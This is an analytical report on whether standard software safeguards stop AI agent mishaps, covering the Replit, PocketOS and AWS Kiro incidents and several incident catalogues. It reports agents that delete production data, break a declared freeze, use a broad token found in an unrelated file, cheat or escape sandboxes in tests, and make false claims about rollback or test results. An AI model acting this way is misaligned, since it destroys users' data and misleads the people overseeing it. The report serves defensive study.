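# Whether ordinary software safeguards are enough against AI agent mishaps

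## Agent mishaps and the safeguards taken from software engineering

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and gives examples of agents that work on code through a command line, manage a mailbox, fill in web forms or authorise cryptocurrency payments. Since 2025, companies and private users have reported agents that deleted databases, files and mail, sent money they should not have, and entered systems outside their task. An agent *mishap* is an event in which the agent's own action through a tool caused harm that its user did not want.

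Vendors have responded mostly with safeguards that software engineers had long before language models: sandboxes, separate development and production systems, previews, rollback, and prompts for human approval. Even if these measures work, that would not by itself show that agent mishaps are ordinary software failures that happen to involve an AI operator. That conclusion needs a separate argument and also depends on exactly what each safeguard does.

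### How an agent acts

A language model on its own produces text. To act, it needs a program around it, which developers call the *harness*. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. When the model needs a tool, it outputs a structured request with the tool's name and the values for its arguments. Anthropic writes that the model "never runs anything on its own"; the harness reads the request, runs the operation and adds the output to the conversation. The model then reads that output and either requests another tool or stops. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes this mechanism in five steps, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes it as a loop.

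If a user tells Anthropic's coding agent to "fix the failing tests", it will probably run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them, and run the tests again, according to the company's guide *How Claude Code works*. The agent chooses each command after seeing the result of the previous one, so an engineer cannot read the whole sequence before it runs, as they could with a script.

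The text of a command is also a poor guide to its *semantic effect*, meaning what it changes in the world. `make test` is harmless in a project whose tests create a temporary database. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the July 2025 incident in which the coding agent of Replit, an online development platform, deleted a customer's live production database. In their rebuild, the tests share the production database, so running `make test` deletes 1,206 records.

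What a call can do depends on credentials and permissions. A *credential* is a password, key or token that proves to a service who is calling. A *permission* is an action that the service or operating system allows that caller to take. An agent that a user starts on a personal laptop has the user's own access, as *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) points out, so it can also find and use any credentials stored on the machine. In April 2026, a coding agent at the company PocketOS ran into a credential mismatch during a task in staging, a rehearsal copy of the system. According to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), the agent found a token in an unrelated file, with far broader permissions than it needed, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database.

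Confusingly, agent products also use "permissions" to mean the harness's own rules about which calls need the user's approval. Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish what the agent can touch from when it must ask.

### Safeguards before and after the action

Because a program stands between the model's request and its execution, there is a moment at which something other than the model can refuse the call. Several safeguards use that moment. Others arrange things earlier, so that even a bad call can do little. Rollback is the only one that does its work afterwards. (Some tools offer no such moment to the developer. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished by the time the developer's program sees it.)

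*Environment separation* keeps development and production systems apart, with different data and credentials. A web shop's programmers, for example, work on a copy of the shop with invented customers, and their machines have no password for the real shop. If someone wipes the copy, they can reload it.

A *sandbox* limits which files, networks and services a process can reach. Phones sandbox their apps, so a game cannot open a banking app's files. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes a version for Claude Code in which the user sets the boundaries in advance and the operating system enforces them on shell commands. Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to limit both file and network access, because a hijacked agent could send out the user's login keys if the network were open, or tamper with files to escape the sandbox and regain network access if only the network were restricted.

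A *command allowlist* names the commands an agent may run without asking. Typical entries are `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, and `git status`, which lists changed files. Allowlists are usually paired with lists of forbidden commands. Anthropic's Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require it to ask, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a broad ban overrides a narrow exception.

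A preview can be a dry run or a plan preview, and the two are easily confused. A *dry run* reports what a command would change without changing it. For example, `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would delete. A *plan preview* is a list of intended steps that a person approves before any of them runs. In the plan mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent reads and searches the project, then presents such a list before editing any source files. The difference matters because the tool itself produces a dry run from the actual state of the disk, whereas a plan is the model's prediction of what it will do.

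A *confirmation gate* is a step at which a person must approve an action before it runs, like the screen where a banking app asks a customer to approve a transfer. Claude Code's manual mode has one before every file edit and shell command. Its auto mode, the default in recent versions, has a second model review most actions instead. That may be a good check, but it is not a confirmation gate because no person approves the action.

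An *interlock* makes an action impossible until a stated condition holds. A microwave oven will not run with its door open, and many software teams set their code repository to block a change until the tests have passed. A tired person's "yes" is enough to pass a confirmation gate, but it cannot override an interlock while the condition fails.

*Rollback* returns a system to an earlier saved state, which engineers call a checkpoint or snapshot. The version history of a shared document is a familiar example. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so the user can rewind. According to Anthropic's guide, these checkpoints cover file changes but not changes to remote databases, APIs and deployments. When a step can't be reversed, the remaining option is a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets the old one. For example, a shop that has charged a card can issue a refund.

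These safeguards depend on different conditions. Separation and sandboxing work if someone sets the boundary well once, after which nobody has to judge individual calls. An allowlist works only if the text of a command is a good guide to its effect. A gate or plan preview works only if a person can tell from the screen what is about to happen, and there is reason to doubt that people can. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files, concluded that neither users nor agents reliably recognise what a tool call will do to a filesystem.

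### Kinds of mishap

A mistyped path, a broken rule or a hostile email can each lead an agent to lose a database, and a safeguard that stops one of these may not stop another. This section therefore sorts mishaps by cause instead of by damage, as *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also does. The eight categories below follow the labelling guide of Wang and colleagues, but some have plainer names.

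- *Wrong target*: the agent acts on the wrong environment, path, recipient, account or amount. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reviews a case in which a helper agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misread the shell variable for the home directory and deleted the user's home directory.
- *Unchecked authority*: the agent takes a high-impact step that a human process would have confirmed, limited or scoped. Coding agents pushed internal screenshots to public repositories under employees' accounts.
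- *Goal overreach*: the agent pursues its goal by leaving its scope. In an OpenAI security test, agents with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat through the company's internal package repository.
- *Instruction disregard*: the agent breaks an explicit rule from its user. The Replit deletion happened during a declared code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system.
- *False report*: the agent states something untrue and somebody relies on it. A support bot for the code editor Cursor reportedly invented a login policy, and customers cancelled their subscriptions.
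- *Failed recovery*: the agent's attempt to repair an error grows into the harm. One agent set out to fix a missing header file and removed the entire toolchain, the set of programs that builds the software.
- *Planted instructions*, or *prompt injection*: the agent obeys text that somebody placed in a web page, email or document it reads. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) lists this as a demonstration, because nobody documented harm to a customer.
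- *Malicious or altered component*: a tool, extension or package that the agent uses is hostile, or changed after the user approved it. One example is a mail server that adds a hidden recipient to the messages an agent sends.

The categories of cause are not sharply separated. When a report lists several causes, Wang and colleagues use the one closest to the agent's decision, and they use unchecked authority only when no other category fits. They also had a model relabel 72 incidents of real-world harm without access to the original labels, and its labels matched the originals in 55 of them. That agreement is decent, but not strong enough to conclude much from a difference of a few incidents between two categories.

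A case from early 2026 shows why labellers disagree. OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent, deleted more than 200 emails belonging to a safety director at Meta, who had told it only to suggest deletions. By her account, the agent had summarised its conversation history to save space, and the summary left out her instruction. If so, the model no longer had the instruction when it acted, and it is unclear whether that counts as instruction disregard. *Verifiable Agent Insurance* classifies the case as destructive action without consent, which avoids the question. Overreach is hard to label for a similar reason. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, scores how far an agent *knowingly* exceeded its scope, while the definition above does not require the agent to know.

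False reports deserve extra attention because they often come on top of another mishap. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that, among file-damage reports where the agent's reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account, such as made-up test results, in 11%. Somebody has to notice a problem before they can roll back the changes, and in most of these cases the agent gave no sign of one.

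### What "classical failure" can mean

A *classical failure* is one whose causes and remedies engineers already knew from earlier software and automation. A reader could accept that engineers knew the causes of a failure without accepting that they knew the remedies, or the reverse.

Some argue that agent mishaps have a familiar cause and a familiar remedy. People ran clean-up scripts against the wrong server long before agents did, and for the same sort of reason: a configuration file pointed somewhere they did not expect. As a remedy, Wang and colleagues recommend *least privilege*, which means giving each program only the rights its job requires, citing Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper.

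The two can come apart because most of these safeguards act on the effect of a call and not on whatever led to it. If the agent has no password for the production database, then the database survives a mistyped path. It also survives a planted instruction, and it survives a model that has gone looking for a way to cheat. Vyskočil and colleagues are a good illustration. They sort the dangers of coding agents into old risks that have grown worse, new risks that came with AI assistants, and "brand new" ones that come from an agent's ability to act in the user's environment. Then they answer nearly all of them with a container, a firewall, a mirror of the code repository that a person checks before anything goes further, and a vault for credentials. None of those is a new idea. (Their paper describes a design and its implementation. It does not measure how many mishaps the design prevents.)

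Even very familiar computing mistakes can also lack a good safeguard. For example, there is still no dependable way to take back a message sent to the wrong person.

There are three separate questions here: whether a safeguard works when it is present, whether it was present in a given incident, and whether its success reveals what caused the failure. After the PocketOS deletion in April, the hosting provider changed its API to delay deletions. If another agent made the same call and the owner cancelled it in time, that would be some evidence that delays work. It would also suggest that the missing delay was part of the reason the April deletion did so much damage. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* provides a public registry that can record facts of this kind, since it codes what an agent could access, whether a safeguard worked and whether real harm followed.

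But recovering the data would not explain why an agent with a staging task took a token from an unrelated file and used it. The agent may have mistaken the production volume for a staging one, or it may have been trying to finish the task by any available route. A delay saves the data in both cases. Finding the cause requires varying it, which Wang and colleagues do with a *matched control*, a copy of the rebuilt incident that lacks only the suspected cause. If agents do the damage in the rebuilt incident but not in the copy, that supports the suspicion, whether or not a safeguard would have caught the damage afterwards.

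## What vendors changed after agents destroyed data

Few people outside the companies involved can recreate an incident and rerun it with one thing changed. The public usually sees only a user's screenshots, the vendor's reply, and a change to the product within days. Three incidents have enough public detail to compare the fix with the harm. At Replit and PocketOS, agents deleted customer databases. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), an agent reportedly deleted a running environment and took a service offline. Nobody has reported lost data at AWS, and Amazon disputes that the agent had much to do with the incident.

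### Replit: one database for testing and for customers

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build and sell business software. In July 2025 he spent nine days making an app for it on Replit by *vibe coding*, which means telling an agent what to build and letting it write the code. He had declared a code freeze and given eleven warnings in capital letters. By SaaStr's account, the agent then got empty results from some database queries and ran destructive commands against the live data. The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

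The agent could do this because the app used a single database for both testing and real users. Lemkin had assumed there were two. The freeze was a request in a chat that nothing in Replit's system enforced, and SaaStr complains that users had no way to enforce a freeze themselves.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin did get his data back, and The Stack (2025) pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. SaaStr's piece calls the agent's claim a "lie" but also offers a more ordinary explanation, that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. That would be enough to explain the claim, because a model with no information about a product's restore feature can still produce a confident answer about it. A user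 who has just lost a database may well believe that answer.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded within days. The main change was to separate development and production databases automatically, which he said would prevent such deletions "categorically". He also pointed to a one-click restore for the whole project and promised a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss the work with the agent without changing the code. According to SaaStr, Replit also gave the agent access to its internal documentation so that it could suggest a rollback when one was available.

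Some of these changes would have helped more than others. Separate databases would very probably have saved the records, because the commands that SaaStr describes would have run on a test copy. A planning-only mode would have protected Lemkin while he used it, and SaaStr notes that he could have kept asking questions during the freeze. But nothing would have enforced the freeze once he switched back. Better restore tools and documentation would not have prevented the deletion, though they might have kept him from believing that his data was gone for good.

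Lemkin never published his full prompts or the complete sequence of events, and The Stack doubts that a quickly made test project deserves the word "production". Neither point changes the fact that development and production weren't separated, which Masad conceded by fixing it. The claim that the agent broke a clear order is less certain, because outsiders can't read the order in context.

### The parts of environment separation

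Separating environments requires separate credentials, separate data and a controlled way to move work between environments. Replit's current documentation, for example, describes all three, along with several of the gaps.

A program usually finds its database through a *connection string*, an address that often includes a user name and password. Programmers try to keep this string out of the code by storing it in an *environment variable*, a named setting that the program reads when it runs. On Replit, the variable `DATABASE_URL` points to the development database in the project editor, the command line and the agent's sessions, and to the production database in the published app. The same code can therefore run in both places without edits, and a careless command from the agent affects the development database because that is the only database address in its session.

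For most apps, Replit's agent can also look at production data through a *read replica*, a continually updated, read-only copy. This lets the agent investigate a bug that only shows up with real customers' records without holding a password that would let it alter them.

Separate credentials don't help if both open the same database, so the data has to be separate too. Replit creates the production database when the user first publishes the app. The user can copy the development data into it, but Replit warns against doing so carelessly because that data can include test accounts and unfinished records. After publication, the app writes to the production database, while the user and the agent experiment on the development database.

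The remaining part is *promotion*, which moves finished work from development into production. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes an early beta in which developers had to move their changes into production by hand. In the current version, publishing copies changes in the *structure* of the development database, such as new tables or removed columns, to production. Replit flags changes that could delete data, lets the user test the app against a converted copy of the production database, and applies the changes only after the user approves.

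An agent can still damage production data through the publishing step. Replit states that its agent cannot modify the production database, and for direct commands that appears to be right. But if the agent removes a column during development and the user approves the publish without reading the warning, production loses that column and its data. If the agent renames a column and the user does not confirm the rename when Replit asks, the data in the old column is also lost. Had Lemkin's agent deleted a whole table under the new arrangement, the customers' data would not have been lost immediately. The deletion would have appeared later on the publishing screen, where Lemkin could have caught or missed it.

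Copied or added credentials create other gaps. The separation covers databases that Replit manages, but a user may have connected the app to an outside database instead, using a connection string stored in the project's secrets. Replit documents how to check for this. An agent that can use such a string can presumably also damage the database, unless the outside provider restricts access.

On Replit's older database system, users who *forked* an app, meaning that they made their own copy to work on, also copied the original's `DATABASE_URL`. Both apps and both published versions then used one database, so somebody experimenting with a copy could change the original's live data. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Masad promised to rule out such accidents categorically. The promise still has value for ordinary new apps, but the delay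 suggests that it is hard to finish separating databases once people have copied credentials between apps.

### PocketOS: a staging task and a production token

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Unlike Lemkin's app, PocketOS had a staging environment, and the agent's task was in it. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, about a day later, before anyone knew whether the data would be recovered.

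The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It tried to fix the credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume, a kind of virtual disk. The token it found was for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to manage what runs there, and Railway deleted the production volume. Crane says this took nine seconds.

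Staging and production were separate environments, but Railway's API manages both, as a hosting company's management API generally does. A caller with a sufficiently broad token can change or delete things in either. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the API runs the operation an authenticated caller names. Deployment scripts had relied on this rule for years. The agent's request contained the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier, a string of letters and digits, but not the word "production", so a person reading it in those nine seconds might also have missed the mistake.

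Staging credentials decide what a program reaches by default. A stray production credential means that someone also has to ask what the program could reach if it used every key within its grasp. For a script, these come to nearly the same thing, because a script uses only the keys that its author named. An agent that runs into an error can go looking for others. On Replit the vendor controls most of what is in the agent's workspace, which makes the second question easier to answer. On a developer's own machine it depends on every configuration file that anyone has left there. (Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how an agent with a staging task came to have the identifier of a production volume. If the staging files contained it, then PocketOS had a second leak besides the token.)

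Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful, with no limit by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project, and that this token was the broadest kind. He also concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create one gave too much access.

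Railway seems to be right that tokens can be limited to one environment, and Crane seems to be right that they can't be limited to particular operations. Abdelwahab lists limits on where a token works but, apart from a separate sign-in system for outside apps, none on what it may do there. A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion. But PocketOS wanted the token for managing domains, probably including those of its live services, in which case it had to work in production. By Abdelwahab's description, even a correctly chosen production token might have been able to delete the production volume, so PocketOS needed one that could only change domains.

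The reports also conflict about how much PocketOS lost. Crane wrote that Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. People arrived that Saturday to collect cars from firms that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists "significant data loss".

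Both are out of date, because Crane posted on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces the post. Abdelwahab says that the customer is back "with all their data". Crane had been talking to lawyers two days earlier and had strong reason to object to a partial recovery, so the two statements together are good evidence that the deleted data came back. However, the word "all" comes from Railway, and Crane's short post doesn't explain how PocketOS combined the recovered database with whatever its customers had entered into the three-month-old copy over the weekend.

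Abdelwahab says the API's deletion spread to the backups in a way that made them *look* unavailable. Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of a disaster, whether or not the customer has asked for backups. Abdelwahab does not say which copy the engineers used. For more than thirty hours, Crane could not find out whether there was anything to restore.

Railway's main change was to delay deletions made through its API. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that a volume deleted this way would remain recoverable for 48 hours, as was already the case for deletions made in the dashboard, the web page where people manage their projects. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting the backups and will review how it presents the token choices.

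Railway's staff knew about the difference between the API and the dashboard. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a forum thread, a customer who had lost a volume around 13 April asked Railway for any restore point it might have. An employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated, and that only dashboard deletions had a 48-hour window. PocketOS lost its volume eleven days after that customer.

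With the delay in place, PocketOS would almost certainly have got its database back that afternoon, because Crane contacted Railway's management within ten minutes and the window is two days long. The company would not have had to rely on a three-month-old copy and spend a weekend reconstructing data. The delay would not have stopped the request, though, and the rental firms would presumably have lost service until somebody restored the volume.

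The delay also seems to hold in practice. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), an August post on Railway's forum, a customer complained that a volume persisted even though each attempt to delete it reported success. Railway's support bot replied that the volume was in its 48-hour window and that no member of staff could shorten it. This is a nuisance for someone who wants to be rid of a volume, but it means an agent can't shorten the wait either.

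However, the delay only protects volumes from deletion through Railway's API, so it does not stop an agent from connecting to the database with an ordinary password and deleting the rows.

Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through Railway's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents access to outside tools. The user signs in through a browser and picks which projects the agent may reach. The tokens expire quickly and are not kept on disk, which is safer than leaving a token with full permissions in a forgotten file. He also claims that an agent cannot "go rogue" because the server offers only predefined tools. But the PocketOS agent called the API directly with a token it had found, so using the MCP server helps only if the old tokens are also removed.

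### Amazon and Kiro: two accounts of one outage

In 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS in mid-December 2025. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people and that AWS wrote an internal report it never published. One source said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* relays an account in which Kiro decided to delete the environment and recreate it.

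Amazon responded in a public statement that attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also disputed the scale, saying that the event affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer inquired about it. The service was Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending.

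The two accounts contradict each other less than the headlines suggest, because Amazon's statement denies only that Kiro's deletion of the environment was the cause, not that it happened. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, a second-hand account from a minor outlet, offers an explanation consistent with both. It reports that Amazon normally required several people to approve a significant change, but Kiro had inherited its supervising engineer's permissions, which were broader than intended, so it could make the change without triggering the approval.

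If that is what happened, the outage required both the excessive permissions and Kiro's decision to delete the environment. Correct permissions would have sent Kiro's plan to a human reviewer, and if Kiro had chosen a different plan, the permissions error would have gone unnoticed, at least that day. Amazon blames only the permissions. In a *Financial Times* quote repeated by Gizmodo, the company called it a "coincidence" that AI tools were involved. Wrong permissions can hurt a company without any AI, but that doesn't make Kiro's choice irrelevant to this outage. It is also unclear whether a human engineer with the same permissions would have chosen to delete the environment.

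There is a similar gap in the dispute over a second incident. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But according to Gizmodo's summary of the newspaper's report, the second incident did not affect any AWS service that customers use. Both could be true if Amazon means that no AWS service was affected, but nobody outside Amazon can tell without the internal report.

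The only new safeguard Amazon names is mandatory peer review for access to production, and it is unclear whether this would have stopped the outage. Amazon's phrase fits a review of who gets which permissions better than a review of each change. Someone reviewing permissions might have noticed that the engineer's role was too broad, while someone reviewing each change would probably have questioned a proposal to delete a working environment. If Cord Cutters News is right, Amazon already required review in December and a misconfigured role bypassed it, so a new requirement helps only if no role can bypass that one too.

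### What a single case can prove

The PocketOS case shows that a staging environment alone may not keep an agent away from production, and the Replit case shows that an agent may break a freeze announced in a chat. Neither case shows how often such failures happen, because people rarely write about an agent that hit a credential mismatch and stopped to ask.

"This control would have stopped it" is a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different. People usually support it by removing the step that the control would have blocked from the record and assuming that everything else stays the same. That assumption is reasonable for a script, which fails with an error if it lacks permission to delete a volume. But the PocketOS agent had already hit an error when it went looking for a token. If the token it found had lacked permission to delete, the agent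 might have asked Crane what to do, or it might have looked for another token. We can't tell which from the incident report, because the agent went through the events only once. Controlled replays can at least show what an agent tends to do next.

Uncertainty about what an agent would have tried next matters less when a safeguard closes more of the routes to the data. Replit's separation closes nearly all the direct routes, provided the agent can't find another credential. Railway's delay works regardless of why the agent makes the call it covers, but fails if the agent makes a different call.

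The people telling these stories also have something at stake. Masad and Abdelwahab were reassuring customers, and Abdelwahab's post also showcases Railway's products. Amazon sells Kiro, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions that Amazon's leadership had set a target of 80 percent weekly use. The users aren't neutral either. Crane's post spends several pages on the failures of Cursor and Railway and very little on how a powerful token ended up in one of his own company's files. Admissions that go against the speaker's interest therefore deserve more weight. Railway admitted that its API offered no undo and that its token page led users towards too much access. Crane confirmed a recovery that made his original complaint less dramatic.

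The agent's own explanation deserves much less weight. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane presents this as a confession, with the agent "on the record". But a model answers such a question by generating new text from the conversation, which by then contained the rules, the deletion and Crane's demand for an explanation. The explanation may be correct, but it would probably read much the same if it weren't. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to treat these self-reported details skeptically.

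There are also more specific reasons to doubt the agents' explanations of their own behaviour. Replit's agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could roll back his database, which was much easier to get right than why it had acted as it did. The one rule that the PocketOS agent quotes at length forbids destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, but the agent deleted a storage volume through Railway's API, which doesn't involve git. Either the agent read the rule more broadly than it was written, or it picked the most similar rule it could find when its user asked for an explanation.

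It is therefore impossible to tell from the confession whether the PocketOS incident was a case of a wrong target or of goal overreach. Abdelwahab leans towards overreach, saying that the agent had come to see deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated, but his only evidence is the event itself. Railway's records can show which token the agent used and which volume it deleted, but these would be the same in either case.

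## What incident catalogues count and what they leave out

An incident catalogue applies one set of rules to many cases, so it can show which kinds of mishap recur. Four catalogues from 2026 cover agents in enough detail to be useful here. They differ on some basic points, such as how often an attacker was involved, mostly because they draw on different sources. None gives the share of mishaps that ordinary safeguards prevent.

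### Where the entries come from

Wang and colleagues had AI models search the web in six rounds and collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. A model then checked each record against the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's post-mortem or the victim's account. The check led to corrections in 76 records, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Two records contradicted their sources. One was a story that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

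Wang and colleagues then dropped the incidents they could not confirm, those where the agent's own choice did not cause the harm, and those they could not rebuild without training a model. Of the 199 left, 72 caused harm in the real world, 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on products, 28 come from vendors' tests, and 10 come from reports on attack campaigns.

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) used bug reports instead. They took 16,586 issues from the public trackers of 13 projects, including Claude Code, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, leaving 789. Three people then read those and confirmed 547. Not all of the 547 are mishaps in the sense used here, because Al Hasan and Biswas also count insecure or offensive code that an agent wrote.

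*The Agent Incident Registry* has the widest scope. Its makers searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and merged 602 candidates into 487 records from 2022 to early September 2026. Each record must include a word-for-word quotation from a source the makers fetched. The quotation proves only that somebody made the claim, so the claim itself may still be false.

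METR lists 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. It found 24 in public documents and 18 in its own tests, and companies supplied two anonymously. The 18 are those METR found most interesting among more than 100 cases of cheating. Wang and colleagues still give the count as 44, so it seems not to have changed since the middle of the year.

Adding up the four totals would count some events twice. The Replit deletion, for example, is in both the registry and Wang and colleagues' catalogue.

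### What went wrong

In 62 of the 72 real-world cases that Wang and colleagues collected, nobody attacked the agent, and only two cases were prompt injection. Of the 89 demonstrated cases, 88 involved an attacker and 76 involved prompt injection. The difference is unsurprising, because people who probe products for weaknesses look for attacks. But security research alone gives a poor idea of what has mostly gone wrong for users.

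Wrong targets caused 23 of the 72 incidents, unchecked authority caused 21, goal overreach caused 10 and disregard of instructions caused 7. The other 11 fell outside these categories. The harm was data loss in 32 incidents, disclosure of data in 10, and a containment breach in 10, in which an agent got out of the environment meant to hold it.

All but four of the 25 wrong-target incidents in the full pool of 199 involved coding agents, so at least 19 of the 23 real-world ones did. Of the pool's 27 goal-overreach incidents, 21 happened in vendors' own tests. Only six happened elsewhere, so at least four of the ten that caused real-world harm must have started in a test, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did.

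Among generative systems that acted themselves, attackers were involved in a larger share of harmful incidents in the registry than in Wang and colleagues' data. The two sets of figures are easy to confuse because Wang and colleagues call any real-world harm "in the wild", while the registry uses that term only for attacks and misuse and labels an event without an adversary a "safety failure". The registry has 92 safety failures, of which 87 caused real harm, but it also covers physical machines that don't run on generative AI. Its breakdown for generative systems that acted themselves has 81 records with real harm, and 34 of those, or 42 percent, had no adversary. The corresponding share for Wang and colleagues is 86 percent.

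Different counting rules probably explain much of this gap. Wang and colleagues exclude incidents in which the agent did what a malicious owner wanted, and they keep attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group. The registry counts misuse and campaigns together with other attacks. The period covered also matters, because the registry reaches back to 2022, and incidents without an attacker in Wang and colleagues' pool rose from 13 of 63 in 2025 to 77 of 136 in the first ten months of 2026. Both catalogues support the claim that agents often do damage without any attacker, but they differ on whether this is usual.

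The catalogues differ even more on broken rules. Instruction disregard makes up about 10 percent of Wang and colleagues' real-world cases, but Al Hasan and Biswas found a broken constraint in 221 of their 547 issues, or 40 percent. They also found 134 destructive operations, 100 cases in which an agent got around an access control, and 86 cases of "deception", by which they mean any unsupported claim to have done something, whatever the reason.

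Part of the difference comes from how incidents are counted. Wang and colleagues give each incident a single cause, while Al Hasan and Biswas apply every label that fits. In one of their cases, a user told an agent to add new code and leave the existing code alone. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, then falsely claimed to have undone the change. That issue is an example of both a broken constraint and deception. A user who gave a clear order probably also has more reason to complain, and will mention the order when they do.

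Al Hasan and Biswas placed 326 of the 547 issues in their top two severity grades, 176 as high and 150 as critical. High means severe damage that takes a lot of manual work to repair, and critical means immediate and irreversible harm. The critical cases include an agent that deleted 3,421 lines of working code and a cloud bill that nobody noticed for six months.

They also try to explain why the failures happened, sometimes assigning several factors to one incident. They attribute 244 incidents to what they call instruction prioritisation failure, in which the agent dropped the user's rule in favour of the task. They attribute 141 to a failure to treat data such as passwords as sensitive, 136 to wrong assumptions about the state of the system, 134 to badly configured tools, 122 to shortcuts such as disabling code that produced an error, and 105 to lost or outdated context.

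These explanations deserve less trust than the counts of what happened. Bug reports rarely include a full record of the agent's run, and some of the evidence is the agent's own confession. Al Hasan and Biswas quote one agent that admitted it had "tried to blame the user", but that admission has the same weakness as the PocketOS agent's confession. They also examined 15 incidents more closely and attributed nine to the model and six to the software around it, but they call this result preliminary.

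METR's list provides little evidence about accidents because METR selected for agents that knowingly overstepped. Its June progress report (METR, 2026) gives breaking out of a sandbox, getting around a safeguard and using exploits to access the internet as examples of overreach. An agent that misreads a path would not qualify. In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent's behaviour involved both overreach and deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

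### Which safeguards should cover which mishaps

The table below is a prediction based on how each safeguard works, not on measurement, and it assumes each is set up correctly. The numbers are the real-world cases in Wang and colleagues' catalogue.

| Mishap | Cases (of 72) | Safeguards that should stop or repair it | What they should miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 23 | Environment separation, for the wrong database; a sandbox, for a path outside it; a dry run, if somebody reads the output; rollback, for lost data | A wrong recipient or amount, when sending mail or money is part of the task |
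| Unchecked authority | 21 | A confirmation gate; an interlock such as a spending cap; a plan preview, if the plan names the step; an allowlist that leaves the step out | Steps that nobody recognised as high-impact; approvals from people who didn't read the request |
| Goal overreach | 10 | A sandbox, with no useful credentials inside it | Damage inside the sandbox, or through a service that the task needs |
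| Instruction disregard | 7 | An interlock that enforces the rule | Rules that exist only in the conversation |
| Planted instructions | 2 | A sandbox that limits network access; a gate on outgoing messages | Harm through the channels that the task needs |
| Malicious or altered component | Among the other 9 | A sandbox; an interlock that blocks a component if it has changed since approval | A component that was already hostile when the user approved it |
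| Failed recovery | Among the other 9 | Rollback; a sandbox | Anything that the snapshot doesn't include |
| False report | Among the other 9 | None directly | The false statement itself |

(The other nine may also include a rare category that the table omits, in which somebody talks the agent into the harm.)

On the most generous reading, separation, gates and the other measures in the first two rows would have dealt with all 44 wrong-target and unchecked-authority cases, or 61 percent of the 72. Adding interlocks that enforce users' rules would raise this to 51 cases, or 71 percent. Adding sandboxes that hold against every overreaching agent would raise it to 61 cases, or 85 percent.

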